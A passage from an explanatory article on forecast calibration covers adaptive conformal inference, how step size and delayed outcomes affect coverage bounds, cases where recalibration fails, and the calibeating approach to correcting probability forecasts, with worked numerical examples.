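Another miss on day 4 would lower α_t to −0.030. The next interval would need a level of 103%, which makes it infinite. An infinite interval can't miss, so α_t would rise by 0.005 a day, but it would stay negative for six days.

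Because infinite intervals stop α_t from falling further, and empty ones stop it from rising further, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The same bookkeeping argument as for the interval that adjusts its own width then shows that after T forecasts, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

In this example, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is 1.9 percentage points. Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step size in their experiments, 0.005, which gives a bound of 18 points. The smaller step makes the intervals steadier, since it would take 23 misses in a row to push α_t from 0.1 to below zero.

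In tests on forecasts of share-price volatility, the method's coverage over two-year periods stayed near 90% for all 12 shares. A version with a fixed level failed clearly on four of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A second test used forecasts of Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, ordered from east to west to imitate election night. The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive version's stayed near 90%.

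In the volatility test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without this adjustment, coverage swung much further from 90%, because errors are larger in turbulent markets.

The step size is hard to choose. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which presents software for these methods, shows that large steps make the widths oscillate and small ones adapt too slowly. It suggests a warm-up period before issuing intervals, because quantiles computed from the first few errors are unstable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a method that adapts when the process starts to shift faster or slower.

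Many infinite intervals are unnecessary. In simulations, *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) found far more of them with a step size of 0.05 than with 0.01. In one setting, the larger step produced infinite intervals for 562 outcomes, but the smaller step's finite intervals missed only 53 of them. A forecaster can prevent infinite intervals by setting a minimum for α_t, but *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) notes that the coverage bounds may then fail.

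Adapting can also make intervals worse when the error distribution is stable. With independent normal errors, El Halabi and Brandt found that raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 made the interval score about 7% worse without improving coverage.

Delayed outcomes make the method slower to adjust. If a forecaster predicts the temperature seven days ahead, it takes a week to find out whether today's interval missed. El Halabi and Brandt show that the method then behaves like seven separate sequences, each of which adjusts once a week. With a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 forecasts, the bound on the coverage error rises from 1.9 to 13 percentage points. In their simulations of sudden changes, longer delays led to deeper drops in coverage.

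### When recalibration fails

Recalibration can make a nearly calibrated forecast worse if there are few past cases. With normal errors and 20 independent cases, an estimated scaling factor at the 90% level has a standard error of about 20%. If the intervals were only 10% too narrow, the correction could easily introduce a larger error than it removed.

A large record doesn't help if the process has changed. Simm and colleagues had 1.6 million calibration cases for each rate, but took them from six simulated days in 2022 and tested the intervals on seven days in 2023. For droplet merging, the correction lowered one model's coverage from 89.5% to 86.4%. They suggest that chance or mild violations of exchangeability could cause such shortfalls. The two are hard to tell apart with so few days, because a few unusual weather patterns could affect many cases. Similarly, for time series foundation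 models, corrections fitted to early forecasts worked less well on later ones.

A single correction also can't repair errors that differ between groups. The analyst who gave the same interval for share returns every day would gain nothing by recalibrating it on all days together, because its average coverage was already 90%.

The analyst could recalibrate calm and turbulent days separately, or divide each error by a forecast of volatility before pooling the errors. Separate recalibration leaves only about 50 turbulent days a year to learn from, and the analyst must recognise turbulence in advance. Dividing by forecast volatility uses the whole record, but works only if the forecast is accurate. Neither approach guarantees the intended coverage probability for every individual case, and no useful method can without further assumptions.

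### Calibeating

Recalibrating a probability forecast as outcomes arrive may discard the forecaster's information. An online procedure can achieve calibration without any such information, so calibration alone doesn't show that the correction kept it. Foster and Hart introduced a stricter goal called "calibeating". They split the Brier score into a calibration error and a refinement score, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. In the long run, the corrected forecasts must have a Brier score no worse than the original forecaster's refinement score. The aim, in the words of *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), is to "beat" the forecaster by its calibration error.

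One simple procedure is to replace each probability the forecaster states with the share of wet days among the earlier days when they stated that same probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on half of all days and 40% on the other half, but it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, of which 0.04 is calibration error and 0.16 is refinement. The procedure soon gives about 80% and 20% instead, so its score approaches 0.16.

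The procedure learns each group separately, so it needs the forecaster to repeat the same probabilities often. A forecaster who states a slightly different number every day would first have to round the forecasts, which could discard information.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether the result extends to other proper scores. Forecasts that are calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every bounded proper score. Calibeating doesn't always carry over, and Foster and Hart give an example of forecasts that achieve it under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. The simple procedure avoids this problem for all proper scores that change smoothly enough with the forecast, including the spherical score.
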